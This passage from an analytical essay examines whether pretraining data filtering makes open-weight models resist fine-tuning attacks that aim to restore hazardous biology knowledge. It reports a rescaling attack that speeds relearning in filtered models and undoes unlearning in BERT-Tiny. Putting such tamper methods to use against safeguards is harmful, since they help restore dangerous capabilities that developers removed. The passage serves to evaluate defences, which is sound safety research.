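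Their argument that it can't has four steps:

1. Different settings of a network's weights can compute exactly the same function, and so give the same output for every input.
2. Converting a model from one of these settings to another doesn't change how much information it contains.
3. The conversion can change how quickly the model learns, because fine-tuning follows the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the slopes may differ.
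4. A guarantee based only on information has to give the same number for all the equivalent settings, so it can't promise more updates than the fastest of them needs.

If $B(I)$ is the number of updates guaranteed when the information is $I$, and $\tau(\theta)$ is the number that the attack needs when it starts from weights $\theta$, then

$$B(I) \le \min_{\theta' \sim \theta} \tau(\theta'),$$

where $\theta' \sim \theta$ means that the two sets of weights compute the same function. (If there is no single fastest setting, the minimum becomes a limit.)

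This leaves open the possibility that every model without the information is slow to learn, even in its fastest version. To rule that out, Rosati and colleagues construct a model that isn't. Its input $X$ is either −1 or 1, the correct answer is $Y = X$, and the model's output is $aX$, with a single weight $a$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$. The output is then always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The loss during fine-tuning is

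$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2,$$

whose slope at $a = 0$ is −1. One update with a step size of 1 moves $a$ from 0 to 1, and the model is then right every time. The weight could have been at 0 because the model had never trained on the task, so the example covers perfect filtering as well as perfect unlearning. No guarantee that relies on missing information alone can therefore promise more than one update.

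A variant with two weights shows that models with identical outputs can respond very differently to fine-tuning. If the output is $abX$, the settings $a = 0, b = 1$ and $a = 0, b = 0$ both always give 0. One update on $a$ solves the task from the first setting, but both slopes are zero at the second, so gradient descent never changes the weights.

The one-weight model learns so fast because its input already contains everything it needs. For a filtered language model, the counterpart would be its knowledge of general biology and its ability to read scientific prose. With most of the background already in place, it might need little training to learn a hazardous subject, even if it had never seen a document about it.

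But we can't use an example with one weight and an ideal step size to predict how fast a model with 6.9 billion parameters learns virology. The example refutes a universal guarantee, which O'Brien and colleagues never offered. The theorem matters more for anyone who hopes to certify an open-weight model as safe by auditing its training data. Such an audit could show that the hazardous documents were missing, but not how long the model would take to learn their content.

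Rosati and colleagues also found that the timing of training data can affect how fast a model relearns a task. They trained a 160-million-parameter language model on a fixed amount of target data, placed at different points in a stream of ordinary text, and then measured how fast it relearned the target task. Relearning tended to be faster when the target data had come late in the stream. If this holds for hazardous text, documents that a filter misses may help an attacker more when they appear late in pretraining than when they appear early.

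### Rescaling the filtered model

The more direct challenge comes from an experiment on two of the biology models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. Before fine-tuning, Rosati and colleagues rescaled some of the weights in each model so that the filtered model would learn faster and the unfiltered one more slowly. The rescaling requires no data or training, and it leaves each model's outputs unchanged apart from rounding error.

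They then fine-tuned all the weights on 1,172 WMDP-Bio questions, in 293 updates of four questions each, and kept another 100 for testing. They ran each condition three times, with the training questions in a different order each time. The table gives the mean final accuracy (%) and the standard deviation between runs. The last column gives the median number of updates before the model first got 60% of the training questions right.

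| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions | Updates to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 ± 1.8 | 60.0 ± 2.2 | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5 ± 5.0 | 45.3 ± 4.1 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 ± 4.4 | 54.0 ± 5.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 ± 7.6 | 42.7 ± 5.4 | 225 |

On the training questions, the rescaled filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one, 69.3% to 68.9%. On the held-out questions, rescaling cut the unfiltered model's lead from 14.7 points to 6.0, closing about 60% of the gap. Held-out accuracy is the better measure of what the model has learned, because a model can raise its training score by memorising answers.

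Both the improvement and the remaining gap are uncertain because the test had only 100 held-out questions. The standard error is about 5 points for one score and about 7 for the difference between two models, though the latter is somewhat smaller because all the models answered the same questions. Averaging three runs doesn't reduce this uncertainty, since every run used the same 100 questions. The remaining 6-point gap could be chance, and the 8.7 points that the filtered model gained from rescaling aren't far outside the range of chance either. The speed comparison is also coarse, since the team checked accuracy every 25 updates and the difference between 125 and 150 is a single check.

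Rosati and colleagues argue that rescaling can reproduce filtering's apparent resistance, because the slowed unfiltered model took longer to reach 60% than the filtered one and ended with a lower held-out score. But before the attack, the slowed model gave the same answers as the ordinary unfiltered model, which O'Brien and colleagues had measured at 52.8% accuracy on the full benchmark. Its 42.7% after fine-tuning suggests that the attack made it worse, and an attacker could use the model as released. Slow learning protects a model only if it lacks the knowledge to begin with, as the filtered model mostly does.

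The experiment also lacks a comparison that the team's theory calls for. If a defence is only as good as its fastest-learning equivalent version, a fair test would rescale both a filtered and an unfiltered model to learn as fast as possible, then compare them. The team rescaled only the filtered model. An attacker could presumably speed up the unfiltered one as well, and filtering might then regain some of its lead.

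The attack was also far smaller than the one against which filtering looked strong. It used 1,172 examples, under 1% of the 160,000 that O'Brien and colleagues used, and they were benchmark questions instead of scientific papers. Fine-tuning on questions teaches a model the format and its shortcuts as well as some biology, so these runs can't show whether a rescaled filtered model would catch up when fine-tuned on papers. Rosati and colleagues also used the simplest form of gradient descent, and they say that other optimisers need their own analysis.

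At one point they call the tamper resistance that O'Brien and colleagues reported "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the particular weights chosen to represent the model. Elsewhere they limit the conclusion to these runs and this training budget, which the results support better. They say filtering can still be useful because it can slow an attack, either by raising the initial loss or by changing what the model has to learn from. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that missing information explains the whole gap between filtered and unfiltered models. As of early October 2026, O'Brien and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

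### A possible shared weakness

Rosati and colleagues didn't test any model that combined filtering with circuit breaking, but a smaller experiment suggests that rescaling could also make a post-training safeguard easier to undo. They took BERT-Tiny, a very small language model trained to sort news articles by topic, and used an unlearning method to make it forget two of the four topics. Ordinary fine-tuning restored its accuracy in 280 steps, compared with 25 steps after rescaling.

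That comparison rests on one run of one tiny model, and the unlearning method wasn't circuit breaking. But if rescaling had a similar effect on larger models, it would weaken both layers at once, so combining them would add less protection than it appears to. The attacker would rescale the weights once, with almost no effort, and the fine-tuning run that followed would both remove the safeguard and teach the missing subject faster.

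The BERT-Tiny experiment also complicates the idea that teaching a model something it never knew is harder than restoring what it has unlearned. A version that had never been trained on the news topics learned the two target topics in about 75 steps, while the version that had unlearned them needed about 252 on average. The biology models showed the opposite pattern. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained version was also bad at the other two topics (34% accuracy, compared with 96%), and telling business news from world news is much easier than learning virology. Even so, the result fits the theoretical point that a model with the right background can learn some tasks very quickly.

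Another of their experiments shows how a poorly tuned attack can make a safeguard look strong. They attached a small classifier to a language model, removed all information about the correct answer from its output, and shrank some of its fixed weights to a fiftieth of their normal size. The median number of fine-tuning steps to recovery rose from 1 to 306. But raising the learning rate by a factor of 2,500 would exactly cancel the slowdown. Such a defence stops only attackers who don't adjust the learning rate.

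Post-training defences often do badly once attackers adapt to them. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while outside testers have found that even the best methods last only several hundred steps. The report that filtering withstands 10,000 steps also comes from the team that built the filter, and Rosati and colleagues used only 293 updates, which is too few to confirm or refute it.

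A stronger test could use the nine models that O'Brien and colleagues have released. Researchers would choose the best learning rate and scaling for each model, fine-tune it on the biology papers for at least 10,000 steps, and test it on closed-book and open-book questions throughout. If models with both filtering and circuit breaking recovered on closed-book questions at the same point as models with filtering alone, circuit breaking would not be making the knowledge any harder to relearn. The open-book scores would show how much earlier the staged attack succeeds.
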